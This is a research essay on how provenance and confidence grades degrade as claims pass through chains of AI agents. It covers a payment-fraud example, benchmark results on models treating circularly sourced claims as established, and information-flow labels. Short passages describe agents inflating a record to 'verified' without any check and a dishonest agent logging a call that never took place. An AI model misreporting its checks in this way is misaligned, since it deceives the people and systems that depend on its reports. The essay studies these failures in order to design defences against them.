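George Hooper's *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699) works out how much reliability a report loses as it passes from person to person. Hooper imagines hearing that he has come into £1,200. If he would pay no more than a sixth of the sum to insure against the report being false, the report gives him five sixths of certainty. If the reporter heard the news from someone else who is equally reliable, Hooper has only five sixths of that, or 25/36 of certainty.

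In general, if each of n relays passes a report on correctly with probability r, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them did so is rⁿ. For five relays at 90 per cent,

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so a chain of fairly good relays delivers the report intact only 59 per cent of the time.

Hooper treats a chain whose reliability has fallen to one half as an even bet on whether the report is true. That is right only if a garbled report is always false. This is practically the case for an account number, because one wrong digit makes it useless. But a garbled report that the supplier has changed banks might still be true by luck. If one such garbled report in five is true anyway, the probability that the report is true after five relays is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.2, or about 67 per cent. This calculation assumes that the originator was right, so it measures only the loss from relaying.

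The loss depends heavily on how relays copy. If each reporter is 100/106 reliable, the reliability of Hooper's chain falls to one half after 12 reporters. At 100/101 this takes 70 reporters, and at 1000/1001 it takes 695. He used the slower rates to argue that written copies outlast word of mouth. Agents can likewise use software to copy the original sentence through hundreds of steps with practically no loss, while every paraphrase is another chance of error.

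Raja uses a simpler rule that gives a chain the grade of its weakest relay. Five relays at 90 per cent therefore get 90 per cent, which hides the accumulated loss. But verbal grades such as "acceptable" and "weak" can't be multiplied, and multiplying guessed reliabilities would give a misleadingly precise result. Raja acknowledges that two passes through the same lossy step are worse than one, but the reference software doesn't yet account for this. A relay can do so by passing on the lowest grade with the number of rewordings. Raja also caps any chain with a missing step at "weak", since nobody can grade a relay that left no record.

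### Two reports or one report twice

Several reports can justify more confidence than any one of them, but only if they are independent. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds after the reports = odds before × likelihood ratio of each independent report

A report's likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the odds that the supplier has changed banks are 1 to 4 before any report, a probability of 20 per cent, and a report has a likelihood ratio of 5.

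| Reports | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 : 4 | 20 per cent |
| one | 5 : 4 | 56 per cent |
| two independent reports | 25 : 4 | 86 per cent |
| two copies of one report | 5 : 4 | 56 per cent |

Once the first report exists, a copy of it is equally likely to be made whether the claim is true or false, so the copy's likelihood ratio is 1. An agent that counts the email and the database note made from it as two sources will be 86 per cent confident in the claim when the evidence supports only 56 per cent.

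In Hooper's scheme for combining witnesses, ten separate chains whose credibility has each fallen to one half give 1023/1024 of certainty when they agree. This treats a half-reliable witness as one who guarantees the truth half the time. But a witness who is as likely to report a falsehood as a truth has a likelihood ratio of 1, and ten such witnesses add no evidence. The result also depends on the chains being separate all the way back. If all ten start from one person, that person's mistake reaches the end of every chain.

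Jiao and colleagues built test cases around this structure. In one arrangement, every page cites the same weak origin directly. In another, two chains of pages seem unrelated but both trace back to the same anonymous post. A recipient that compares only the last page in each chain would mistake them for independent sources.

If two agents separately read the same email and report the same account number, it is unlikely that either misread it. Their agreement can raise the grade for the email's wording, but not the grade for its sender. However, two agents running the same model may share a weakness, such as confusing two characters in a poor scan.

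Relays can attach an origin identifier to every claim so that software counts distinct origins instead of messages. Raja lets agreement raise a grade only if the chains share no relay, they start from independent sources, and at least one meets a minimum grade by itself. It also caps the increase. These are good safeguards, but a fraudster can send one email from a lookalike address and another from a free mail account, so that claims from one author carry different identifiers. If a relay can't establish that two origins are separate, it should report "independence not established" and leave the grade unchanged.

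### Summaries, mergers, translations and confidential sources

Hadith scholars distinguished passing on exact words from passing on the meaning, and often held the latter to a stricter standard because it depended on the transmitter's understanding. A summary passes on the meaning, so its wording needs its own grade, while the grade for the sender can stay with the original email. Wang and colleagues add that a claim's citation can be irrelevant, or relevant without supporting the claim, and that systems should treat contradicted claims and omitted evidence as separate cases. A digest line linked to the bank-account email has a citation but omits the fact that the message was unsigned.

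Rewording can also remove restrictions. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) uses "semantic laundering" in this second sense, to mean a summary, paraphrase or translation that keeps the content but loses its security labels. In its example, a note about a bug in "Project Titan authentication" becomes "Improved login security" after two rewordings. Software that searches for the project's name to find text covered by a confidentiality agreement then misses the note. Keeping the label outside the prose avoids both problems.

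When a relay merges sources, the conclusion's grade depends on whether it needs all of them. "Pay £8,000 to the new account" needs both the amount, from a signed invoice, and the account number, from an unsigned email, so its grade can't exceed the lower of the two. If each source supports the same fact on its own, the relay can use the higher grade. A careful relay keeps the amount and the account number as separate claims, so that the email's low grade doesn't lower the grade of the amount.

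It is difficult to separate the influence of different sources inside a language model. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), when a model reads several sources together, one can currently only assume that its output carries all their labels. *SPA* (2026), a security design for agents, enforces this in software. It labels data by how far the system may trust it and gives a model's output the lowest trust level of any of its inputs. The model can't raise this level by phrasing the text more confidently, because it doesn't write the label.

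A translation needs the same caution as a summary, even when it keeps every sentence. If the supplier writes in German that the director has *beantragt* (applied for) the change and the translator writes "approved", a request becomes a decision. A second translation by another model can count as a new check on the wording, but not as a second source for the claim.

Sometimes the relay knows the origin but is not allowed to reveal it, for example when an employee reports a suspected fraud in confidence. The relay can write "origin known, withheld" rather than "origin unknown", and grade the source on its own authority. The recipient should record that it is relying on the relay's judgement. Withholding the origin also hides whether two confidential reports came from the same person. Giving each source a random pseudonym solves this if all the relays use the same list. A plain hash of the name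 would not be safe, because anyone could hash every employee's name and look for a match.

### Whether every message ends up weak

If each output takes the lowest grade among its inputs, and agents remember what they have read, one unsigned email could eventually lower the grade of everything the company's agents write. Security engineers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* using sensitivity labels, which spread in the same way because an agent that encounters sensitive data treats everything afterwards as sensitive. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it.

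In a task of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, routing messages through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points compared with the ideal arrangement, in which agents that need each other's results talk directly. Confining sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread of labels, but Gregory and colleagues found that no arrangement stopped it entirely. They concluded that systems need a controlled way to relax labels. The simulation used no language models, so it shows how labels spread under fixed rules but doesn't measure how much useful work a real company would lose.

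In Raja's own test on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, the system could cover at most 4.8 per cent, mainly because its content checker returned "unverifiable" for most ordinary prose. The weakest-link rule was not the main cause, but the result suggests that combining a strict rule with a weak checker can leave most claims uncovered.

The objection is therefore sound against grading whole agents or whole conversations, but much weaker against grading single claims, because the unsigned email affects only one of the digest's forty items. Relays can also avoid attaching labels from inputs that played no part in the output. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into a given tool call. In a test with one agent, it removed 50.0 per cent of the unnecessary labels, with an episode miss rate of 3.9 per cent. Each missed flow could inflate a grade, so this trade-off suits a morning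 digest better than a payment.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a cleaner method by Siddiqui and colleagues. Software identifies the messages that influenced an answer and has the model write the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer can have a better label because the model didn't see the other messages when writing it. This requires a second run, and someone must still ensure that the excluded messages don't influence the new answer through the selection.

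The usual way to improve a weak grade is to make a new check. If someone phones the supplier on the number in the contract, the claim about the account immediately has a better basis. Until then, the low grade is correct, and if an agent hid it because many other messages also have low grades, the payments agent would be back to guessing.

### A record for the bank-account message

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, argues for carrying a claim's verification status as structured data tied to the claim. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed such a record through five agents. It held the claim and its support status, source, evidence and history. At each step, software checked that the output was valid and contained a claim, that the status, source and evidence matched what the agent had received, and that the history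 had the right number of entries.

These checks catch a dropped or altered status, but they compare each output only with what that agent received, so an agent that accurately repeats a wrong status passes. Cao and Dou also asked every agent for a "concise verified summary", although nobody had verified anything. Developers should keep the word "verified" out of such instructions, because the agent may then claim a check that nobody made.

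The following typed record is an illustration and not an existing standard. It adds the original statement and gives each grade a basis that points to a step in the history:

```
claim:     The supplier has a new bank account ending 4471.
original:  "Our finance director has approved a new bank
           account. Please send future payments to ...4471."
origin:    email 0912
history:   1 mail server        SPF softfail, DKIM none,
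                                DMARC fail
           2 inbox agent        reworded, no check
           3 summarising agent  reworded, no check
grades:    sender     not established  (step 1)
           wording    reworded twice   (steps 2, 3)
           authority  not checked      (no basis)
```

The mail server's results stay in the record, much as ARC keeps the results from before a mailing list changed a message. Software fills in everything except the claim, so the language model has no opportunity to improve a grade. An inflated version might have the same claim and original, but end like this:

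```
history:   1 mail server        SPF softfail, DKIM none,
                                DMARC fail
           2 inbox agent        verified
           3 summarising agent  confirmed with inbox agent
grades:    sender     established      (step 2)
           wording    exact            (step 3)
           authority  established      (step 3)
```

Step 2 doesn't name a check. Step 3 is self-licensing because the summarising agent asked the inbox agent whether the inbox agent's own report was right. Software can reject this version if the record allows only named checks and lists which grades each check can support. For instance, a DKIM pass could support a grade for the sending domain, but never for authority. Software can also compare the account number in the claim with the one in the original, and compare the original with the stored email.

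If a clerk then rings the supplier and the director confirms the account, an accurate record adds a fourth step: "clerk rang contract number; director confirmed ...4471". The grade for authority can rise. The grade for the email's sender should stay at "not established" unless the director also confirms sending it, because the call is a new source for the claim, not a check on the email.

A dishonest agent could write the same fourth step when no call took place. The record would still satisfy every rule above, and only checking the telephone log would reveal the lie.

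## How language models inflate or lose provenance

Many agents have no typed record of provenance and pass it on only in the sentences they write. Several studies from 2026 measured how much of it survives. Some can be lost even when a model rewrites a single sentence.

### Hedges lost in one rewrite

A radiology report suggested that the widened space behind a patient's breastbone might be due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other diagnoses. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence and gave the disease as the cause. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, use this case to introduce their measurement of how often models change the certainty of what they rewrite. They had five models paraphrase 397 sentences stating scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models also rewrote the findings for a newspaper and the radiology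 sentences for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain, without knowing which was which.

To test this judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare 240 of the pairs. People often disagreed about certainty, but the judge's verdicts were closer to the group's average than a typical person's were.

Depending on the model and the task, 12.5 to 75.3 per cent of the rewrites changed the level of certainty. Newspaper versions changed it most. Most models inflated certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. Llama 3.3 70B, however, weakened the radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them, and on scientific findings Llama and GPT-5.4-nano erred about equally in both directions. Some of the imbalance could arise because a hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it. But on the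 scientific findings, four of the models strengthened 50 to 75 per cent of the least certain sentences and weakened only 20 to 50 per cent of the most certain ones.

Repeated paraphrasing increased inflation only in the medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. If each paraphrase had independently inflated 20 per cent of the sentences still intact, the total after five would have been 67 per cent, so compounding the rate from a single paraphrase would have overestimated the inflation here. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

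A larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. The share of newspaper versions with changed certainty fell from 74.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano, although it inflated less. Instructions help somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty, the average share of newspaper versions with changed certainty fell from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent. The instruction about certainty also brought inflation and deflation roughly into balance. However, a payments agent needs the one message about the bank account to be right, and errors that cancel out on average don't help with that.

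Summaries remove some kinds of hedges more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that transcript summaries had a lower rate of hedges overall, and of conversational hedges in particular, but a higher rate of formal ones. A summary can therefore sound suitably cautious after losing much of the speaker's hesitation. A hedge also gives less information than a provenance claim. "The director may have approved a new account" keeps some doubt, but the payments agent still doesn't learn that the report came from an unsigned email.

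### Labels lost in summaries and memory

Language models also lose explicit labels. When Hu marked claims as unverified, models lost that status in ordinary summaries in 10 to 13 per cent of cases, and in notes written for an agent's memory in 36 to 90 per cent, depending on the model.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of memory consolidation, in which a model rewrites stored notes to keep them manageable. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, consolidation kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how it could be used. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. The paper also describes a test in which systems condensed their working context when it grew too long, and on average only 17 per cent of the user's constraints survived. Most survived when a separate pass extracted them and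 kept them in place.

The paper infers that rewriting, not shortening alone, causes the loss of constraints. It cites a comparison on software tasks in which agents that replaced old tool results with placeholders solved as many problems as agents that summarised them, at lower cost. A summarising agent could likewise shorten the bank-account email to "change of bank details, see email 0912", which is shorter than the digest line and inflates nothing.

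*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) tests a memory system made of typed records, each of which keeps a claim's source and role. The system outperformed existing memory designs on two benchmarks, but writing the records takes extra computation.

### One hunch behind five pages

A model can also inflate a claim by mistaking copies for separate sources. Jiao and colleagues built LaunderBench to measure this. Each scenario has a question about something invented and five web pages, each showing which of the others it cites. One question is about the melting point of "Karneth bronze". Four pages state it confidently as 924 °C, and all four cite the blog of a hobbyist with a garage furnace, who never got a clean thermometer reading and offers the number as a hunch. GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was well established and that multiple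 sources documented it.

Of the 100 such weak-origin scenarios, 96 have a matched control, in which the same claim rests on at least two independent primary records. For the bronze, these are a laboratory report and an entry in an alloy registry. Without controls, a model could get a perfect score by doubting everything. A flagged version of each scenario adds an editor's note that the claim is unverified and goes back to one unsupported source.

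The subjects are fictional so that models can't answer from memory. Claude Opus wrote the scenarios, software set the citation links, and software and GPT-5.5 screened the first drafts, rejecting about 40 per cent. A judge model read each answer and decided whether it presented the claim as established. Its verdict matched the majority verdict of five human annotators on all 72 sampled answers.

Seven of the twelve models called the weakly sourced claims established in 29 to 96 per cent of cases. The other five (o3, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models) did so in at most 5 per cent of cases and still accepted 79 to 100 per cent of the controls, so they weren't simply cautious about everything. In the flagged version, no model called the claims established in more than 4 per cent of cases. The six models with the highest rates cited agreement among several sources in 79 per cent of their wrong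 answers.

The prompt asked the models to be accurate about the strength of the evidence, so the rates may be higher in ordinary use. When Jiao and colleagues removed the request to assess the evidence, GPT-4.1-mini's rate rose from 74 to 82 per cent. The request also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 too cautious. It accepted 76 of the 96 controls with the request and 94 without it.

The citation pattern seems to matter too. When each page cited the one before it, much as agents relay a message, GPT-4.1 accepted 33 of 34 weak claims. When every page cited the origin directly, it accepted 7 of 33. The two groups contain different scenarios, so the citation pattern may not explain the whole difference.

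A recipient is most likely to mistake a tentative claim for an established one when it never sees the original source. In a smaller test with 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini called 0 claims established when every page repeated an explicit caveat, 2 when only the original page had it, and 23 when the model saw only the confident copies. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better, with 0, 0 and 5. The payments agent reads only the digest, so it is in the same position as a model that sees only the copies.

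The rates may not generalise to other scenarios. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 helped to build the test and also took it, so Jiao and colleagues had o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write two smaller sets of scenarios. The same five commercial models did badly on these sets, and the other commercial models again did well. But the average rate among the five was 67 per cent on the original scenarios and 31 and 39 per cent on the new ones. The division between models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

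Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real cases of circular reporting, many of them involving false claims on Wikipedia. Given only the repeated claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Claude Opus presented 1. For ten cases, they then added the unsourced Wikipedia edit in which the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still accepted 7 of the 10, as many as before, apparently treating the edit as another agreeing source. Opus accepted none, but it recalled some of the hoaxes from training, so the real cases are a less clean test than the invented ones.

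### Changing only the citation links

In the main scenarios, the original source often contains signs of its own weakness, as the hobbyist's blog does. A model could therefore do well by noticing an admission of guesswork, without working out that the other pages depend on that source.

To separate these explanations, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page has the same neutral style. The two versions in a pair differ only in two citation links, which trace the claim to a single registry entry in one version and to two independent entries in the other. A model that follows the links should call the claim established more often when it has two origins.

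Only three of the twelve models responded decisively to a second origin. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases with one origin and 93 of 100 with two. The counts were 12 and 71 for o3, and 0 and 50 for Claude Opus 4.8. No other model's count rose by more than 11.

| Model | Main test: weak claims called established | Main test: controls called established | Links only: one origin | Links only: two origins |
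|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
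| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Claude Haiku and Sonnet almost never accepted a weak claim in the main test, but with neutral wording they accepted most claims that had only one origin. When Jiao and colleagues then rewrote the original entries as personal guesses and ran the pairs again, no model called more than 4 of 100 claims established, whether there were one or two origins. The wording of the origin influenced every model, while the links strongly influenced only three.

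The neutral version is more relevant to the bank-account message, because a fraudster doesn't describe his email as a guess. An agent that looked careful in the main test might still count the email and the database note copied from it as two sources.

The links-only test can't establish that the other models ignored the links. A model might notice that there is only one registry entry and consider it sufficient. Similarly, Opus may have accepted only half the two-origin claims because it wanted more than two registry entries. Jiao and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro after they had settled on the panel of twelve. It accepted 18 cases with one origin and 99 with two, so models from three companies can use the links.

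### Correct diagnoses and confident answers

Some models recognise a weak origin when asked but ignore it in ordinary answers. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not among the twelve, identified all 100 weak-origin cases when asked to label the source type. Without that request, it described 32 of the same claims as established. Gemini 2.5 Flash also identified all 100 but accepted 29 in its ordinary answers.

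In 30 of the scenarios, Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini progressively more help. With an explicit list of all the citation links, the model still labeled 22 claims as established. That number fell to 6 when the prompt named the original sources, to 4 when the model received its own structured diagnosis, and to none when the prompt stated the source type.

More detail about a chain can make a model worse at telling relayed reports from first-hand ones. GPT-4o made no errors when it read who had told whom in ordinary sentences, but when it received the same chain as a list of links, it inflated 29 of 60 relayed reports to first-hand. A record therefore needs a grade as well as a history of who passed the message to whom.

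### What the next agent receives

Jiao and colleagues then tested a handoff. A model read the pages and wrote a short briefing, then in a separate step answered the question from the briefing alone. In some runs they attached a label with fields for the value, its source type (such as "single unverified origin" or "circular reporting"), whether anyone had verified it, and the basis. The table gives the number of weak-origin cases out of 100.

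| Model | Identified as weak when asked | Called established, from its own prose | Called established, with its own label attached | Called established, with Claude Opus's briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weak cases, yet 76 of the 100 answers written from its own prose briefing called the claim established. With its label attached, only 3 answers did, in the 3 cases it had labelled wrongly. The loss therefore happened when GPT-4o put its findings into prose. A label helped GPT-4o-mini much less because it had misjudged 77 of the cases.

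When Claude Opus supplied the labels, all four models rejected every weak claim and accepted all 96 controls. Jiao and colleagues describe this as simple instruction following, because the prompt told the answering model to take the label into account.

The models followed wrong labels almost as consistently as correct ones. Jiao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini label the scenarios, and it marked 41 of the 100 weak cases as independently sourced. The four answering models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 answers they gave with a wrong label, and in none of the 236 they gave with a correct label. If the inbox agent marks the fraudster's email as verified, the payments agent will therefore probably accept it, and a typed field will make the error more persuasive than vague prose would.

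The choice of labeller is therefore critical, and a test on weak claims alone can mislead. Mistral-7B marked all 100 weak cases correctly but recognised only 1 of the 96 well-sourced ones, because it called nearly everything weak. In a payments system, it would deflate the grade of almost every genuine message. Nine of the 20 models that Jiao and colleagues tried as labellers made no mistakes on either kind of claim, and some of those nine are cheap.

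Who wrote the final wording mattered more than its format. The four answering models accepted all 384 controls and none of the 400 weak claims, whether the label appeared in JSON or in a fixed English sentence filled in by software. Jiao and colleagues also had Opus write a briefing in free prose and explicitly told it to explain how the value was grounded. The answering models again accepted no weak claims, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 controls, because Opus sometimes added caveats that went beyond its judgement of the source. An inbox agent with good instructions might likewise protect the company from the fraudster while casting doubt on some honest suppliers.

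These handoffs were simpler than a morning digest because each carried a single claim and the pages always showed their citations. In ordinary use, an agent may have to work out which sources copied from others. Jiao and colleagues also didn't test deliberately false labels.

### Five agents in a row

The claims in Cao and Dou's five-agent chains came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. Each agent wrote a summary for the next. In some chains all five agents ran the same model, and in a mixed chain each ran a different one. All five models were small and open, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

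In the text-only chains, an agent received just the previous agent's sentence. In the others it also received the provenance fields and had to return them with the claim. A classifier compared the claim at each stage with the original to decide whether the meaning was still the same. In the mixed chain the results were:

| Stage and model | Claims unchanged, text only | Claims unchanged, with fields | Outputs that preserved the fields |
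|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Qwen3 8B | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2: Gemma 3 4B | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 3: Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 4: Mistral 7B | 41.6% | 95.8% | 64.6% |
| 5: Granite 3.3 8B | 31.3% | 95.7% | 99.9% |

By the end of the text-only mixed chain, 28.9 per cent of the claims had gained new information and 20.7 per cent contradicted the original. Chains with a single model lost less. Their share of unchanged claims fell from 74.7 per cent at the first stage to 62.7 per cent at the last when they passed on only text, and was still 97.0 per cent at the last stage when they used fields. The mixed chain ran in only one order, so its steep fall at the fourth stage may be due to Mistral, its position in the chain, or the earlier models' changes to the text.

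The fields clearly helped, but Cao and Dou's design doesn't show why. Agents with fields had to return the claim in a separate slot, which may have encouraged them to copy it instead of summarising it. A chain with a slot for the claim but no provenance would have tested this explanation. The text-only chains had no stated grade to lose, so the fall from 93.5 to 31.3 per cent measures how the claims themselves changed, not how often agents drop a warning.

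Each preservation rate in the last column compares an agent's output with the record that agent received. Granite's 99.9 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 99.9 per cent of the original records reached the end, because Mistral, the agent before it, had failed to preserve more than a third of them. If Granite received a damaged record and copied it exactly, that counted as a success. If the software gave Granite a correct record instead, Granite's rate wouldn't show that Mistral had lost it.

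If Cao and Dou counted the same claims at every stage, between 64.2 and 64.6 per cent of records survived the whole mixed chain. A record survives only if all five agents preserve it, so survival can't exceed the lowest preservation rate at any stage, 64.6 per cent. The failure rates add up to 35.8 per cent, so at least 64.2 per cent must have passed every stage.

In the single-model chains the failures were spread more evenly, with preservation rates between 84.3 and 93.6 per cent. There the same reasoning gives only a wide range, from 52 to 84 per cent. If the failures at different stages were independent, the result would be

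0.905 × 0.843 × 0.919 × 0.936 × 0.915 ≈ 0.60

About four records in ten would then have failed at some stage, although no single stage lost more than 16 per cent. Cao and Dou leave measuring how many records survive the whole chain to future work. Their results support having software fill in the record, because models sometimes fail when they have to copy it themselves.

### Doubt inside the model

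Prose and labels record what an agent concluded but often omit how close the decision was. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that chooses among three search queries. In one case it gives the best query a probability of 95 per cent. In another it gives the same query 36 per cent and its rivals 34 and 30. It sends the same query both times, so a recipient that sees only the query can't tell the firm choice from the near tie. Any method the recipient uses to estimate the risk must give the same estimate in both cases, because the input is the same.

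Shi and colleagues therefore propose sending part of the agent's internal state along with its text. As a language model processes and generates text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which may contain signs of uncertainty that the final text lacks. The sending agent could convert them into a risk score or a few extra inputs for the next model, or send some of them directly.

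In their experiment, Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answered questions with the help of a web search. The questions came from HotpotQA, a collection in which an answer often requires facts from several documents. Shi and colleagues had the model answer each question 20 times and grouped the answers by meaning. They then measured how widely the answers were scattered by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

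where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all 20 answers agree, H is zero, and it rises as they scatter. Questions with a high H counted as uncertain.

A predictor then had to identify the uncertain questions using what the first agent passed on. The AUROC in this table is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen uncertain question above a randomly chosen certain one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

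| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| final answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures look better than they are. Shi and colleagues report that 77 to 82 per cent of questions were uncertain, depending on the level of difficulty. If the comparison in the table used the same labels, a predictor that called every question uncertain would have been right about 79 per cent of the time. The answer alone and the numerical score do worse than this, the description in words only equals it, and only the hidden states clearly beat it. The hidden states also have the highest AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of uncertain questions.

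The experiment measured only whether a predictor could recover the first agent's uncertainty. In a separate comparison of several models, Shi and colleagues found that an uncertainty signal made the downstream model less overconfident in every case. That result supports sending some signal, but it doesn't show that hidden states work better than words in a real handoff.

### Readable fields against hidden states

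The hidden states ranked the questions better than the numerical score did, but this doesn't establish Shi and colleagues' claim that a single number carries too little information. To rank the questions, the predictor that reads the hidden states must itself turn them into a number. The sender could run the same predictor and attach the result, and the recipient could then rank the questions just as well from a readable score. The experiment shows that hidden states are a good source for calculating a score, but not that the recipient needs the states themselves. Shi and colleagues also argue that the states may reveal why the agent was unsure, such as a conflict between sources, which would help the recipient choose between searching again and asking for clarification. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

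Entropy has a more basic limitation for provenance, because it measures whether a model would give the same answer again, and a model can be consistently wrong about a source. When Jiao and colleagues reran the weak-origin scenarios three times with random sampling, GPT-4o-mini called about 90 per cent of the claims established, with hardly any variation between runs. A measure based on repeated answers would probably treat most of these answers as certain. The inbox agent may likewise give the same account of the unsigned email every time. The missing signature is a fact about the email, and the mail server's result already records it.

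Hidden states are also impractical between companies, because the sender needs access to its model's internals and the recipient needs a compatible model. An auditor can't read hidden states, and ordinary software can't compare them with a log as it can a field that reads "DKIM none". Shi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend pairing hidden states with readable summaries where people need to inspect the result.

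Internal signals could still help where the doubt arises in the model's own reading. Suppose the inbox agent reads a blurred scan and wavers between an account number ending in 4471 and one ending in 4477. To alert the payments agent to this doubt, the record could include a score calculated from the inbox agent's hidden states, listed as an estimate beside the reports of checks. Nobody appears to have compared such a score with a typed provenance field in the same test, so the results of Jiao and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues can't be combined into one ranking. On present evidence, provenance should go in fields that software copies, with prose to explain them.

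### Which models the tests cover

Jiao and colleagues collected answers from commercial models between 28 June and 29 July 2026, and the strongest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Belem and colleagues' rewriting tests included models up to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Cao and Dou used only small open models, and Shi and colleagues used a single model with 1.5 billion parameters to compare carriers. None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which were among the strongest public models in December 2026. No outside replication of the three handoff experiments seems to have appeared yet.

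The newest models may well make fewer of these mistakes. Even inexpensive recent ones did better than GPT-4o on LaunderBench's main test. GPT-5-mini accepted none of the 100 weak claims and GPT-5.4-nano accepted 7. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also accepted no weak claims on that test, and it accepted 53 of 100 single-origin claims once the pages were neutrally worded. A low rate on the main test therefore doesn't show that a new model follows the citations. Developers could check this by repeating the links-only test with that model, and then testing the handoff with a digest that contains many claims.

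## How a recipient should use a grade

Even with an accurate grade, the payments agent still has to decide whether to pay. The decision depends on how likely the message is to be sound and how much harm a mistake would do, so the same grade can be good enough for one action but not another.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the message is sound, which here means that the new account really belongs to the supplier. Acting on a sound message brings a gain B, acting on an unsound one brings a loss C, and doing nothing counts as zero. The expected result of acting is

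pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero when p(B + C) > C, so the agent should act when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose paying the supplier on time is worth 1 and paying a fraudster costs 20. The threshold for paying is then 20/21, or about 95 per cent. According to another line in the digest, the supplier wants to move a call to Thursday. A correct calendar entry saves about as much trouble as a wrong one causes, so the threshold for moving the call is 50 per cent. If each message has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, the agent should move the call and hold the payment.

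The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If prompt payment of an £8,000 invoice is worth £400 to the company, the ratio is 20. For an £80,000 invoice, the possible loss is ten times as large but the gain may still be about £400, which would raise the threshold to 99.5 per cent. If the bank could usually recover half of a misdirected payment, the threshold for the smaller invoice would fall to about 91 per cent.

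People can also set such limits in advance. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes permissions that users choose for each action Claude takes: always allow, needs approval or block. A user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval for other actions. These permissions are simple, but they don't depend on the grade. If every payment needs approval, the clerk gets the same request for an account the company has used for ten years as for one that appeared this morning.

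### From a grade to a probability

The probability in the formula must cover everything the payment depends on, and most grades cover only part of that. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure of the sender, 95 per cent sure that the sender has authority over the account, and 95 per cent sure that nobody garbled the number. If these are independent and the payment depends on all three, the chance that all hold is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. Each probability would have to reach about 98.4 per cent for the payment to pass the threshold.

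The same check can also support different probabilities for different kinds of message. Suppose genuine emails pass a certain check four times as often as forged ones. If 1 per cent of requests to move a meeting are forged, a request that passes is about 99.7 per cent likely to be genuine. Fraudsters have much more to gain from bank details, so suppose 25 per cent of emails about new accounts are forged. One that passes is only about 92 per cent likely to be genuine, which is too low to justify the payment. These figures are invented, but a company could estimate its own from past cases.

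### Checking before acting

The payments agent can also have someone call the supplier on the number in the contract. Suppose the call costs K and always reveals whether the message is sound. Calling first has an expected result of pB − K, because the agent then pays only if the message is sound. Calling is better than paying at once when K < (1 − p)C, and better than doing nothing when K < pB.

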